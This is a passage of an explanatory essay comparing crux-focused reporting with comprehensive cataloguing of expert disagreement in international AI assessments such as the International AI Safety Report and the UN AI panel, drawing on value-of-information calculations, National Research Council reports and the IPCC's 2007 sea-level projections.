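# Reporting decisive disagreements or the full range of views in international AI assessments

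## How international AI assessments report disagreement now

In an international scientific assessment, appointed experts review existing research for governments without doing new research. The best-known assessments come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research. There are now two such assessments of artificial intelligence. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit of governments in 2023, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body, published its first report in July 2026.

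AI experts disagree about many questions, including how fast AI systems will improve, how they will affect employment and whether people can keep control of the most capable ones. An assessment cannot cover every dispute in full, and ministers do not have time to read about them all, so its writers have to choose which disagreements to present to governments and how much space to give each.

Suppose a couple wants to buy an old house and hires two surveyors, who disagree on three points. One thinks the crack in the back wall comes from subsidence, and the other thinks it is only old plaster. They also disagree about whether the roof will last eight years or twelve, and whether the kitchen dates from the 1930s or the 1950s. The couple has money set aside for a roof either way, and the kitchen's age doesn't affect whether they should buy. But they should walk away if the crack comes from subsidence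 and buy if it doesn't. The dispute about the crack is a *crux*, or decisive disagreement, meaning that the option a given decision-maker should choose depends on how it is resolved.

The surveyors could report only or mainly on the crack, which would be *crux-focused reporting*. Or they could record both opinions on all three points. That would be *comprehensive cataloguing*, which means recording every serious expert view on a question, whether or not it bears on a present decision. The couple would probably prefer the report on the crack, but a conservation officer deciding whether to protect the building would not, because the date of the kitchen may be the only one of the three disputes that matters to her. Whether a disagreement is a crux depends on who is reading and what they have to decide, and close to two hundred governments might read an AI assessment.

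### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 mandated a shared evidence base on advanced AI. The UK then commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the work (UK government, *International AI Safety Report* page, 2024). An interim report came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) followed in February 2026.

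More than 30 people wrote that edition under Bengio's lead, and they "jointly had full discretion over its content". Over 30 countries and international organisations, including the European Union and the OECD, nominated members to an Expert Advisory Panel, which gave only technical feedback. Companies, civil society groups and senior researchers also commented on drafts, and the writers incorporated their comments where they thought it appropriate. The writers make no specific policy recommendations, and they narrowed the scope from 2025 to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities. Governments advise on the text but do not approve it, whereas in the IPCC they approve the summary for policymakers, the short version that officials are most likely to read.

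The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short list of principles and procedures, sets out explicit rules for handling disagreement in the first report. The writers must state clearly where consensus exists in the wider expert community, acknowledge where and why experts disagree, and present the debate objectively. When members of the Expert Advisory Panel disagree among themselves, the Chair first seeks consensus. If that fails, he decides, and members who still differ may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

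The requirement to say "where and why" experts disagree is useful, because a reader who knows why two experts disagree can often tell what evidence would settle the matter and whether it is worth waiting for. But the rules don't tell writers to favour the disagreements on which a decision depends. If anything, they encourage listing the full range of views, since they call for reports that aim to be comprehensive about the capabilities and risks in scope. This applies to subjects rather than opinions, but covering every subject tends to lead to covering every opinion too. The government wrote these rules for the first report and its interim version, and planned to review them before any later edition. According to the UK government (2025), the 2025 report followed them. It is less clear how closely the 2026 team had to follow them.

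In the 2025 report, the experts admitted that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", as quoted in Global Relay's *First international AI safety report says our choices and judgment are key*. A government can't tell from this statement alone which questions are major and which are minor.

The 2026 edition goes further by setting out evidence gaps and challenges for policymakers in each section. An evidence gap is a question that an assessment's authors judge research cannot yet answer with confidence. On AI-generated scams and blackmail, for instance, Bengio and colleagues write that individual harms are well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe they are remains limited. Presenting the gaps alongside policymakers' challenges makes them more relevant to the work of government. However, the edition does not name specific decisions and their options,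 so officials still have to work out which decisions would change if a particular gap were resolved.

An evidence gap differs from a disagreement. Experts can agree that nobody has counted the victims of AI-assisted fraud, yet draw opposite conclusions on questions where evidence is plentiful. A list of gaps covers the first situation well but the second badly, because it leaves out who believes what. For example, Bengio and colleagues write that AI progress to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. Serious people expect each of these futures, and a government deciding how large a testing institute to fund would like to know how many, and on what grounds. Bengio and colleagues did see this need, and for this edition they drew on scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research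 Institute to help policymakers understand the range of outcomes.

### The UN panel

The General Assembly established the UN panel on 26 August 2025 with resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It asked the panel for one annual report, and for thematic briefs when the panel thinks them necessary. The report is to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a standard phrase for such bodies, which means that it informs decisions without recommending one. The mandate excludes military uses of AI.

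According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, an open call drew over 2,600 applications, the Secretary-General recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The members serve in a personal capacity, no more than two share a nationality, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that the panel has not adequately demonstrated its independence. The members elected two co-chairs: Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, and Bengio, who therefore has a leading role in both assessments.

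The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote its preliminary report in about six weeks and published it in July. In a press release on 1 July, the panel said it would publish its first comprehensive report in 2027. Its next annual report is due to inform the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting of governments and other parties, in New York in May 2027.

The UN panel's preliminary report describes its mandate as being "to document international scientific consensus and disagreements", but the panel started without a procedure for documenting disagreement. Tony Oweke, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who once represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains why in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments could not agree on detailed operating principles and settled for a vague resolution. The panel's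 co-chairs and vice-chairs therefore had to devise the rules from scratch, whereas in the IPCC all member states together decide the rules, including how the body prepares and approves its reports.

So far, that freedom has produced a text in which the members' own disagreements are hard to find. They affirm their "broad, but not unilateral" agreement with the findings (presumably they meant "unanimous") and add that no member has to endorse every point, but they do not record which points any member declined to endorse. Their statement has no equivalent of the footnote or appendix that a dissenting adviser to the first Safety Report could request.

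At the launch, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, Ressa said that when 40 scientists from 40 contexts have to agree, they build towards the centre rather than drift towards the most alarming claim. She said the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", and the minimum on which everyone agreed. This does not quite match the disclaimer, because every member could endorse each point of a minimum that all accept. A floor is useful to a government that wants to know what it can safely take for granted, but much less useful if the government wants to know how far above it serious people think the truth may lie.

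Some disputes did remain after the process. In a box on elections, the panel notes that some experts link recent cases to AI-enabled interference and that others contest this, but it does not identify the experts or explain why they disagree. In a more useful passage on the economy, the panel writes that forecasts of AI's effect on productivity diverge because forecasters make different assumptions about how quickly firms will adopt AI and how many new tasks it will create. A finance ministry can then ask which assumptions fit its own country.

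The passage on productivity comes from a list of seven evidence gaps near the end of the report. The other six are:

- the shape of AI's effects on the labour market
- how far AI helps non-state actors to misuse chemical and biological technologies
- AI's environmental footprint, for which standard measurements do not exist
- the effects of the global AI supply chain, from mining to disposal
- whether the existing instruments of AI governance work
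- AI's cumulative effects on individuals and societies

The panel offers these seven gaps as examples and does not rank them or tie them to decisions. They also differ widely in kind. The productivity gap involves a current disagreement between forecasters, the environmental one is largely a call for better record-keeping, and the one on chemical and biological misuse concerns the conditions under which somebody could deliberately start a pandemic. A government with the money to investigate one gap would get no guidance on which to choose. The panel's members state that they aimed to cover some of the most pressing opportunities and risks, not all of them. They therefore judged what was pressing when they chose their subjects, but not when they listed the unanswered questions.

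### The evidence dilemma

Both groups of authors describe what they call the evidence dilemma. Bengio and colleagues write that governments that act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI puts more weight on the danger of waiting, because by the time policymakers have the evidence they need for a consequential decision, the moment for it may have passed.

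The speed of AI progress makes the problem worse. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length grows between threefold and eightfold in the year between annual reports. At the launch on 1 July, Ressa said that the panel's figures ran through May and that May already felt like a while ago.

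If governments could afford to wait, it would hardly matter which disagreements an assessment contained. Research would settle many of them before anyone had to act, and a long unsorted list would do little harm in the meantime. The dilemma removes that comfort. Governments will decide while the experts still disagree, and what officials have read about the disagreement will be part of what they decide on. The authors of an assessment can then let them down by leaving out the one dispute that would have changed the choice, or by burying it among forty that would not. (Doing nothing for another year is also a choice, and it too may rest on a contested view of how much time remains.)

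The method that Ressa described, which asks the most evidence of the most contested findings, tends to exclude disputes about future systems or include them only in a weakened form. These disputes have the least direct evidence behind them because the systems do not exist yet. The method is a prudent way to establish facts, but it works against telling governments what experts disagree about. The UN panel still writes in its executive summary that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks may lead to catastrophic outcomes. But the summary does not indicate how far the 40 members differ over the likelihood of such outcomes, or what the more doubtful members would need to see.

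### What the panel's members said in September 2026

On 21 September 2026, the day the UN panel released its first thematic brief, several members spoke publicly in New York about how people discuss AI risk. The Straits Times published AFP's account as *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. AFP had asked about Jacob Coxon, a former employee of the AI company Anthropic, who had claimed earlier that month that the people building AI think it might wipe out humanity before the decade ends. Joëlle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, answered that scientists should work on separating what they know from what they do not, and that investing in fear was not much help. Ressa complained that talk of AI risk had long swung between extinction and indifference, when the truth was "far more nuanced and sophisticated".

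Bengio was more specific about where the disagreement lies. He distinguished what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only plausibly extrapolate from that knowledge, and according to AFP, experts still disagree about the extrapolation. He called for a rational global discussion that considers both the uncertainty and the severity of the risks. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) describes a similar division in its own contents, between what a recent incident shows and where such incidents might lead.

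If Bengio is right, the experts disagree where governments most need their advice. A government that wants to test, license or restrict the next generation of systems has to extrapolate from the present one, because it can't observe systems that don't exist yet. In the remarks that AFP reported, none of the three speakers named the particular disputes that divide the panel or the decisions that depend on them. Neither body appears to have issued a further report, brief or set of procedural rules in the weeks since.

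The next editions could take any of three approaches. Supporters of crux-focused reporting think an assessment should cover only or mainly the disagreements whose resolution would change a policy decision. Supporters of comprehensive cataloguing think it should record every serious expert view, because nobody can be sure in advance which ones a government will need. Supporters of a conditional map think it should state, for each decision and set of values, which disagreements matter and what follows from each answer, so that every government can find what applies to its own decisions and values.

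## The case for reporting only disagreements that would change a decision

An official reading the assessment may have an afternoon for it, and by the end of the week she has to advise a minister on whether to fund a testing institute or make AI developers report accidents. If the report gives thirty disputes a page each, she will probably read the first few and any that newspapers have covered, and she may never reach the one her advice depends on. Supporters of reporting only decisive disagreements think she would be better off with a five-page report that includes that dispute.

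The volume of research makes her task harder. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025, yet evidence on basic matters such as what people use general-purpose AI models for remains minimal, according to *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025). The paper concludes that somebody has to separate the useful findings from the rest. Supporters of crux-focused reporting would add that nobody can do this without knowing what the audience needs to find out, and for a government that means knowing what it has to decide.

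*The current bottleneck is political will*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers what to tell policymakers in only five paragraphs. Its author wants to reach the 100 to 1,000 people whose beliefs will determine how much political will there is to govern AI. Its list of points opens with the claims that superintelligence is a real possibility and that it is near. These are the author's own conclusions, and other experts dispute them. An official who read the five paragraphs would know what the author thinks, but not which dispute to ask her own advisers about.

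Supporters also claim that most expert disputes leave the best option unchanged. Governments choose among a handful of options, whereas experts' estimates can fall anywhere on a scale, so one option usually stays best over a wide range of estimates. CFG, a European think tank, provides a possible example. In CFG's *AI Preparedness*, its researchers describe five paths that AI might take, from a plateau to a takeoff in which AI systems automate their own improvement, and then propose twenty policies meant to hold up on all five. Experts argue fiercely about which path is likeliest. If CFG is right about its twenty policies, a government could adopt them without waiting for the answer. (A policy that performs acceptably on every path may still not be the best one on any of them, so the dispute could matter to a government that wants more than an acceptable result.)

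The third claim is that naming the decisive disputes helps researchers and debaters use their time well. *Why They Disagree* (2025) describes public debates about AI risk as loud and hard to interpret, because it is unclear whether the experts differ over facts, forecasts, mechanisms, terminology or values. In the hundreds of expert conversations it covers, opposing sides rarely disagreed about current facts. If that holds generally, another careful review of current facts will leave most of the disagreement unresolved. The study also warns that more information is unlikely to resolve disagreements rooted in values. An assessment that named the forecast or mechanism on which a decision depended would at least give researchers something to investigate.

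### The formal test

Take a government that is considering a safety rule. The rule would cost 5 (in billions of euros, say) and would prevent an accident that causes a loss of 100. If the government adopts the rule, it pays 5 for certain. If it doesn't, it loses 100 with probability p, which is an expected loss of 100p. The two options are equally good when p is 0.05. This probability is the *decision threshold*, above which acting is better than not acting:

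p* = cost of acting / loss averted = 5 / 100 = 0.05

Now suppose experts fall into two equally credible camps. One camp puts the probability of the accident at 0.02 and the other at 0.20. A government that has to choose without knowing which camp is right should use the average, 0.11. Doing nothing would carry an expected loss of 11, so the government should adopt the rule and pay 5.

The government would do better if it could learn which camp was right before choosing. If the 0.02 camp is right, it would skip the rule and accept an expected loss of 2. If the 0.20 camp is right, it would adopt the rule and pay 5. The two cases are equally likely, so the expected cost is 3.5, the average of 2 and 5. Learning who is right therefore saves 1.5 on average.

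This saving is the *value of information*, the expected gain to a decision-maker from learning the answer to a question before choosing. The general formula for perfect information is:

value of perfect information = E[max over options of utility] − max over options of E[utility]

Here E is the expected value, an average weighted by probability, and utility is how good the result is for the decision-maker (in this example, the negative of the cost). In the first term the government learns the answer and then picks the best option for it, while in the second it has to pick one option for all the possible answers. With the numbers above, the first term is −3.5 and the second is −5, so the difference is 1.5.

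Next, suppose the camps say 0.20 and 0.60. They disagree more than before, but both figures are well above 0.05, so the government should adopt the rule whichever camp is right. It pays 5 either way, so learning which camp is right is worth nothing.

| The two camps' estimates | Gap between them | Expected cost of choosing now | Expected cost of learning first | Value of learning who is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
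| 0.02 and 0.20 | 0.18 | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.20 and 0.60 | 0.40 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

With two options, a dispute about probability is a crux when the threshold falls between the camps. How credible the government finds each camp affects only how much the answer is worth. If it gave the 0.20 camp one chance in six of being right, the two options would look equally good and learning the answer would be worth 2.5, the most it can be worth in this example. The value of the answer is also the most the government should give up to get it, whether in research money or in harm from delay. In the original case, if waiting a year for a study would do more than 1.5 worth of damage, the government should adopt the rule now and skip the study.

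"Perfect information" here means knowing which camp has the right probability. Knowing whether the accident will happen would be worth more, because a government would then pay for the rule only when the accident was coming. Even in the dispute between 0.20 and 0.60, this knowledge would be worth 3. But an assessment can't provide it. At best, an assessment can help a government judge which camp has the better estimate.

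The example also assumes that the rule removes the whole loss, which real rules seldom do. If it removes only a fraction r of the loss, the threshold becomes the cost divided by r times the loss. A rule that prevents half the loss has a threshold of 0.10. A rule that prevents a tenth of it has a threshold of 0.50, which makes the dispute between 0.20 and 0.60 decisive. The disagreement that matters may therefore be about how well the rule works rather than about the danger itself.

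The same goes for disputes about what a rule would cost. *Incorporating Uncertainty into Decision Making*, a chapter of a 2013 National Academies report, observes that when the US Environmental Protection Agency regulated pollution, uncertainty about health effects historically received the most attention, and uncertainty about technology and economics received less. AI assessments risk the same imbalance. The International AI Safety Report covers capabilities and risks at length, but a government deciding whether to license AI developers may depend just as much on a dispute about how many small firms licensing would drive out of business.

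### From decision analysis to the National Research Council

*The Value of Information in War* credits Ronald Howard, a Stanford professor, with inventing information value theory in 1966, and explains the theory with the example of an umbrella. If there is a 10% chance of heavy rain, which would ruin a $500 suit, the expected loss from going without an umbrella is $50. An umbrella that costs, say, $20 is therefore worth buying, as it would be at any chance of rain above 4%. A forecaster who put the chance at 60% would disagree strongly with the 10% estimate, but you would buy the umbrella on either forecast.

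The discipline influenced two American reports on how to assess risks to health and the environment. The earlier one, *Understanding Risk*, came from a committee of the National Research Council in 1996. *Understanding Risk* noted that critics sometimes found risk analysis of little help in making decisions, even when it had added to scientific knowledge. The committee wanted analysts to get the science right and also to get "the right science", meaning analysis of the questions most relevant to the decision. Analysts should choose which analyses to do based on what would inform the decision, and their methods for describing uncertainty should concentrate on the uncertainties that matter most to it.

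That is close to crux-focused reporting, but the 1996 committee also wanted industry, environmentalists, citizens' groups and other affected parties to help frame the problem from the start. It thought agencies were more likely to err by consulting too narrowly than too widely. It wanted analysts to address a relevant outcome even when they had no systematic way to study it, so that readers would not take silence to mean zero risk. A list of disputes drawn up on these principles might be quite long.

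The later report, the National Research Council's *Science and Decisions* (2009), advised EPA on an assessment system that had become very slow. The agency had been working since the 1980s on its assessment of trichloroethylene, a common groundwater contaminant linked to cancer, and did not expect to finish before 2010. Meanwhile, the council pointed out, state and federal agencies kept making decisions without knowing whether those decisions protected anyone's health. Scientific inquiry has no natural end point, so assessors without a decision in view can always justify another study.

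The *Science and Decisions* committee proposed that officials first set out what they might do, and that assessors then compare the merits of those options. Under the older model, which another committee set out in 1983, officials considered options in light of whatever the risk assessment found. The *Science and Decisions* committee also wanted uncertainty described only in as much detail as the decision required. In one case, assessors reviewed their plan against the problem they had agreed to address and found that more than a third of the possible analyses were unnecessary.

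The committee explained in words what the formula shows, that information has zero value for a decision if it leaves the preferred option unchanged. It called this result common and expected, even for research that scientists rightly admire. In its example, an agency is considering banning an old technology. A small survey of how many businesses still use it could be worth a great deal, because both the benefit and the cost of the ban depend on that number. A large, well-designed study of the underlying hazard could be worth very little if the agency would make the same choice whatever the study found.

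The committee also criticised EPA's distinction between "known" and "likely" human carcinogens. Experts can argue at length over which group the evidence puts a chemical in, but in many regulatory settings the agency treats both groups alike and estimates their risks in the same way. The committee saw no reason to spend resources on choosing between the labels unless somebody gave a clear reason for needing to, though it accepted that the labels might help in communicating with the public. A supporter of crux-focused reporting would want AI assessors to apply the same check to disputes over definitions, such as whether a given system counts as artificial general intelligence.

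The committee expected few assessments to suit a formal calculation, which needs clear decision rules and numerical estimates that agencies often lack. For the rest, it suggested a written argument for how a piece of information would change the decision-maker's choice and how that change would lead to a better outcome. For example, experts might disagree about whether outside testers can detect dangerous capabilities in an AI model before its release. If testers can, a government should perhaps require such tests; otherwise, it might do better to spend the money on limiting the damage afterwards. This reasoning is enough to identify the dispute as a candidate crux, even if nobody has estimated how likely the tests are to work.

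The committee recognised that starting from the options has limits. Some complex problems may call for a thorough risk assessment before anybody considers controls, an approach it credited to the Clean Air Act. The committee also worried that budget cuts would leave EPA unable to do the more advanced analysis it recommended. The UN panel could hardly have done much analysis of this kind in the few weeks it had for its preliminary report. EPA also had an advantage that no AI assessment has. Its assessors worked for the agency that would make the decision and could ask it what it was considering.

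### Double crux

The word "crux" came into discussions of AI risk partly through the Center for Applied Rationality, a California non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning. Its instructors teach a technique called *double crux* for two people who disagree about a question. They look for a second question on which a change of mind would lead each of them to change their answer to the first. For example, two advisers might disagree about whether to require tests before an AI model is released, and find that each would switch sides if they changed their mind about whether testers can detect dangerous capabilities. They can then examine the evidence on testing instead of arguing about the policy. Sabien calls the material preliminary and tentative in *Double Crux*, a chapter of the Center's handbook.

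Double crux differs from the test in decision analysis because it concerns what two people believe, and neither needs to have a decision to make. Two experts may find a question on which their whole disagreement about AI risk depends, but the answer is of no use to a minister whose threshold for acting is below both their estimates. A minister's choice may also depend on a dispute about compliance costs that neither expert has ever thought about. Researchers have run experiments to find cruxes between people who disagree about AI risk, but they looked for questions that would change the participants' forecasts.

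*CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that break a large question into smaller ones, uses "crux" in a similar way, to mean a subquestion whose answer helps people update their beliefs about the large question. For example, one candidate crux for whether the United States will have a recession within two years is whether investment in AI data centres will plateau or contract within six months. The answer could shift a forecaster's estimate considerably, but a finance ministry that would keep the same budget whether the chance of recession was 20% or 40% could ignore it.

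### What people have proposed for AI assessments

Nobody discussed here has called for an AI assessment to leave out every dispute that would not change a decision. The closest proposals are milder.

The most significant source may be a public discussion involving Bengio, given his role in both assessments. *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of*, Digital Watch's summary of the discussion, reports that he and another speaker, Nelson, said a layer of "policy options" was missing between scientific evidence and legislation. They suggested that scientists outline possible courses of action without dictating the choice. This would supply what the National Research Council wanted first, a set of options against which to test each dispute. But the summary does not record either speaker saying that assessors should then drop disputes that would not affect the choice.

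The United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) calls for the UN panel to produce work that applies directly to the decisions governments face, without prescribing policy. A panel could follow that advice and still record every serious opinion, as long as it explained how each one was relevant to a decision.

The Carnegie Endowment (2024) proposed narrowing the subject of the annual report. The UN would cover a broad range of AI issues over a cycle of several years, while a separate international body, led mainly by independent scientists, would assess the risks of advanced AI every year. This would give the annual report a manageable scope, but a narrow subject can still contain many disputes that affect no decision, and it may exclude a dispute that does. For instance, a government's decision about whether to limit advanced AI might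 depend on a dispute about the economic benefits it would give up.

Another way to narrow an assessment is to rank risks by how dangerous experts think they are. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did this with a Delphi study of 272 experts, in which participants give judgments over several rounds and can revise them after seeing the group's answers. The ranking did not account for the cost or feasibility of reducing each risk. The paper acknowledges that decision-makers might prefer to focus on risks that are both severe and treatable, and suggests a further Delphi study of possible remedies. That second study would come much nearer to identifying disagreements that would change a decision. If every expert's estimate of a danger is far above any plausible threshold for action, the danger belongs at the top of the ranking, but disagreement about its probability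 would not change what a government should do.

Other proposals favor broader reporting. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended that the UN panel give a comprehensive, objective and timely assessment of AI's opportunities and risks. It also stressed that the panel would need to keep up with rapid advances, unlike most scientific panels, whose subjects change slowly. A supporter of reporting only decisive disagreements would say that a panel that reports once a year cannot be both comprehensive and timely, and should give up comprehensiveness.

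### Should a wide dispute get space because it is wide?

Some readers will find the second row of the table hard to accept, because they think a government ought to know if half the experts put the chance of a disaster at 20% and the other half at 60%. Tucker and colleagues argue that an independent scientific panel is valuable precisely because it shows where understanding is contested, and they criticise the UN panel for presenting a consensus that smooths over disagreement. They don't claim that the widest disputes deserve the most space, but someone who shares their view might reasonably think so.

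The width of a disagreement is a fair guide to its importance when an assessment's writers know nothing about the decisions their readers face. If a government's threshold for acting were equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, it would have a 40% chance of falling between 0.20 and 0.60 and only an 18% chance of falling between 0.02 and 0.20, so the wider dispute would be more likely to affect the decision. But writers usually know more than that. Many of the measures that governments consider for AI, such as incident reporting or independent testing, cost little compared with the disasters they might help prevent. Any measure that costs less than a fifth of the loss it averts has a threshold below 0.20, so the wider dispute makes no difference to whether it is worth adopting. The narrower dispute is decisive for every measure that costs between 2% and 20% of the loss.

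The wide dispute does matter for expensive measures. Suppose the government is also considering a moratorium on training the most capable models, which would cost 30 and avert the same loss of 100, so that its threshold is 0.30. Learning whether 0.20 or 0.60 is right is now worth 5, while the dispute between 0.02 and 0.20 is worth nothing, because the government should reject the moratorium either way. An assessment for a government that was seriously considering a moratorium should therefore give the wide dispute a prominent place. (Governments with different costs would also have different thresholds.)

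A crux-focused report can still tell a government that is considering only the cheap rule about the wide dispute. It can state in one sentence that experts' estimates run from 20% to 60% and that every estimate in that range justifies the rule. The official then knows she can act despite the disagreement, which is probably more useful to her than four pages explaining it. The writers do have to state what follows for the rule, and a body with a mandate to avoid prescribing policy would have to word this as a conditional: if the rule costs 5 and averts a loss of 100, any estimate in this range favours it.

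A more serious objection is that a wide split might mean neither camp knows much, in which case the true probability could lie outside the range. Suppose the government thinks there is a 10% chance that both camps are wrong and the true figure is 0.01. Resolving the dispute then has a value of 0.4, because the answer might lead the government to drop the rule. That is about a quarter of the value of resolving the narrower dispute for the same rule. A wide split can therefore be a reason to report how reliable the experts' estimates have been, but it is a weak reason to describe the dispute at length.

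## The case for recording the full range of views

An AI assessment has readers other than the official who has to advise her minister by the end of the week. A labour ministry may want to know which forecasts of job losses to plan for. A small state may be deciding whether to run its hospitals on a foreign company's model, and a research funder may be looking for unanswered questions. The small state may care most about a dispute over how well AI models handle minority languages, which would probably not appear on a short list of decisive disagreements about advanced AI. The writers don't know what all their readers have to decide, but if they record every serious view, each reader can take what she needs, even for a decision nobody foresaw when the report came out.

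Leaving a view out also makes it hard to notice that the writers were wrong to do so. *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, Hulme's chapter on how the IPCC reaches agreement, quotes John Houghton's foreword to the climate-science volume of the IPCC's first report in 1990, which mentions "a minority of opinions which we have not been able to accommodate". Readers can't tell from that sentence what the opinions were or who held them. If the volume had listed them, someone could have checked ten years later whether research had supported them.

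Supporters of cataloguing also think that visible dissent makes an assessment more credible. Hulme attributes to the philosopher Nicholas Rescher the argument that when a scientific body publishes credible minority views, outsiders can see that its procedure treated those views fairly. Judges and members of parliament often disagree in public, and people still accept their rulings and laws. Hulme also cites a 2018 experiment in which groups of similarly qualified experts reached quite different conclusions from identical evidence. He uses it against the view that equally well-trained people should draw the same conclusion from the same evidence, so that dissent suggests bias or a lack of effort. If such differences are normal, readers should be a little suspicious of a long report by dozens of experts that records no dissent, as Tucker and colleagues were of the UN panel's report. The IPCC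 allows formal minority reports on its summaries for policymakers, but participants rarely use them, and some critics want the IPCC to encourage them.

The last argument concerns the *tails* of a distribution, meaning the outcomes that are unlikely but extreme. Suppose 40 experts estimate the probability of a serious AI accident. Thirty of them say 1% and ten say 20%. The strongest statement that all 40 can sign is that the probability is at least 1%. If the government that was considering a safety rule with a decision threshold of 5% reads only this statement, it may well decide against the rule. But the average of the 40 estimates is 5.75%, so if every expert is equally likely to be right, the government should adopt it. The agreed statement leaves out the higher estimate, which a quarter of the experts hold and which changes the decision.

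### The IPCC's sea-level range in 2007

Supporters of recording the full range of views can cite the IPCC's Fourth Assessment Report, published in 2007. In a summary for policymakers, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. That range included the expansion of warming water, the melting of glaciers outside the polar regions and the gradual response of the ice sheets, but left out any acceleration in the rapid loss of ice from Greenland and West Antarctica.

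Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (*Science*, 2007) that governments now needed a full exploration of uncertainty more than they needed consensus. Michael Oppenheimer, a Princeton professor, had been a lead author of several IPCC reports, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Climate scientist questions consensus process*. According to the long extracts in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus*, rapid ice loss had already had a significant effect on sea level over the previous 15 years, and models without it could not fully explain the observed rise. In early 2002, for example, a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf in Antarctica disintegrated within about five weeks. The glaciers behind it then sped up, apparently because the shelf no longer held them back. The ice-sheet models of the time captured neither the collapse nor the acceleration.

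The summary did mention that the ice sheets might contribute more, but its main figures had a lower upper bound and a narrower range than those in the IPCC's previous report in 2001. Policymakers would therefore have thought that scientists had become more certain, when the recent observations gave scientists reason to be less certain. The 2001 summary had included a numerical estimate of West Antarctica's possible contribution after 2100. The 2007 summary did not mention West Antarctica, although it holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres. Oppenheimer and colleagues thought that the writers could have used other methods where the models failed, such as *expert elicitation*, in which specialists give their own estimates of a quantity and its uncertainty.

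They also described an earlier failure of the same sort. From 1974, scientists projected ozone depletion using models of how gases react with one another. Most researchers discounted reactions of another type, and nearly all the models omitted them. Some scientists worried about the omission, but the assessments played it down until 1985, when researchers reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, which the missing reactions turned out to explain.

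Not everybody accepted this account of the sea-level range. *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), a letter to *Science*, called several of the article's statements misleading and objected to the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. Hansen (2007), a climate scientist, was on Oppenheimer's side and thought scientists had been too cautious about ice sheets: "We may rue reticence, if it serves to lock in future disasters." "Forced consensus" may also not be the right name for what happened. An abstract reproduced in Curry's *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012) describes how an earlier consensus on West Antarctica broke down between the 2001 and 2007 reports. On that account, the number disappeared because the experts could no longer agree, not because they pretended to, though the effect on a reader of the summary is much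 the same.

However, the case is awkward for supporters of cataloguing, because the missing dispute was also a crux. Suppose a port can build a sea wall high enough for a rise of 60 centimetres, or spend an extra 4 million euros on one that will cope with any plausible rise. If the sea rises by more than 60 centimetres, the lower wall will fail and cost the port 100 million euros, so the higher wall is worth the money if the chance of such a rise is above 4%. A planner who took 18 to 59 centimetres for the whole range would build the lower wall, but one who knew that some specialists put the chance at, say, 10% might well build the higher one. Anyone who had asked which disagreements would change a coastal government's decision would have listed rapid ice loss near the top.

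Supporters of recording the full range of views would answer that the writers in 2007 surely knew how much depended on the ice, but left it out of the figures because they had no model they trusted. If assessors may drop disputes, they will be tempted to drop the ones that are hardest to quantify, even if they are important. Requiring them to print every serious view removes that temptation.

But the IPCC did have something like a catalogue. Oppenheimer and colleagues acknowledge that the chapters behind the summary explained the models' limitations, and that these caveats became cryptic or disappeared in the summary. Policymakers still focused on the range in the summary. The article also suggested that full assessments might be needed no more than once a decade, and that smaller groups, perhaps even competing ones, should write short reports on particular dangers such as the ice sheets.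 That proposal is at least as close to reporting decisive disagreements as to cataloguing.

### Two existing catalogues

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is probably the largest catalogue in the AI field. Its March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks, which are documents that classify AI risks. The team searched the literature and found 17,288 articles and reports. They screened 7,945 of them using a machine-learning tool, which also indicated when further screening was unlikely to find anything relevant. They read 91 in full and kept 43. Experts recommended another 122 documents, of which 31 qualified.

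The team then sorted the risks in two ways. One scheme records whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional and whether it happens before or after the system's release. The other groups the harms into seven domains, such as misinformation, and 24 subdomains. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, the database links each entry to its source, with quotations and page numbers, so readers can check it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) records that the database grew from about 770 categories of risk in August 2024 to over 1,700 in December 2025.

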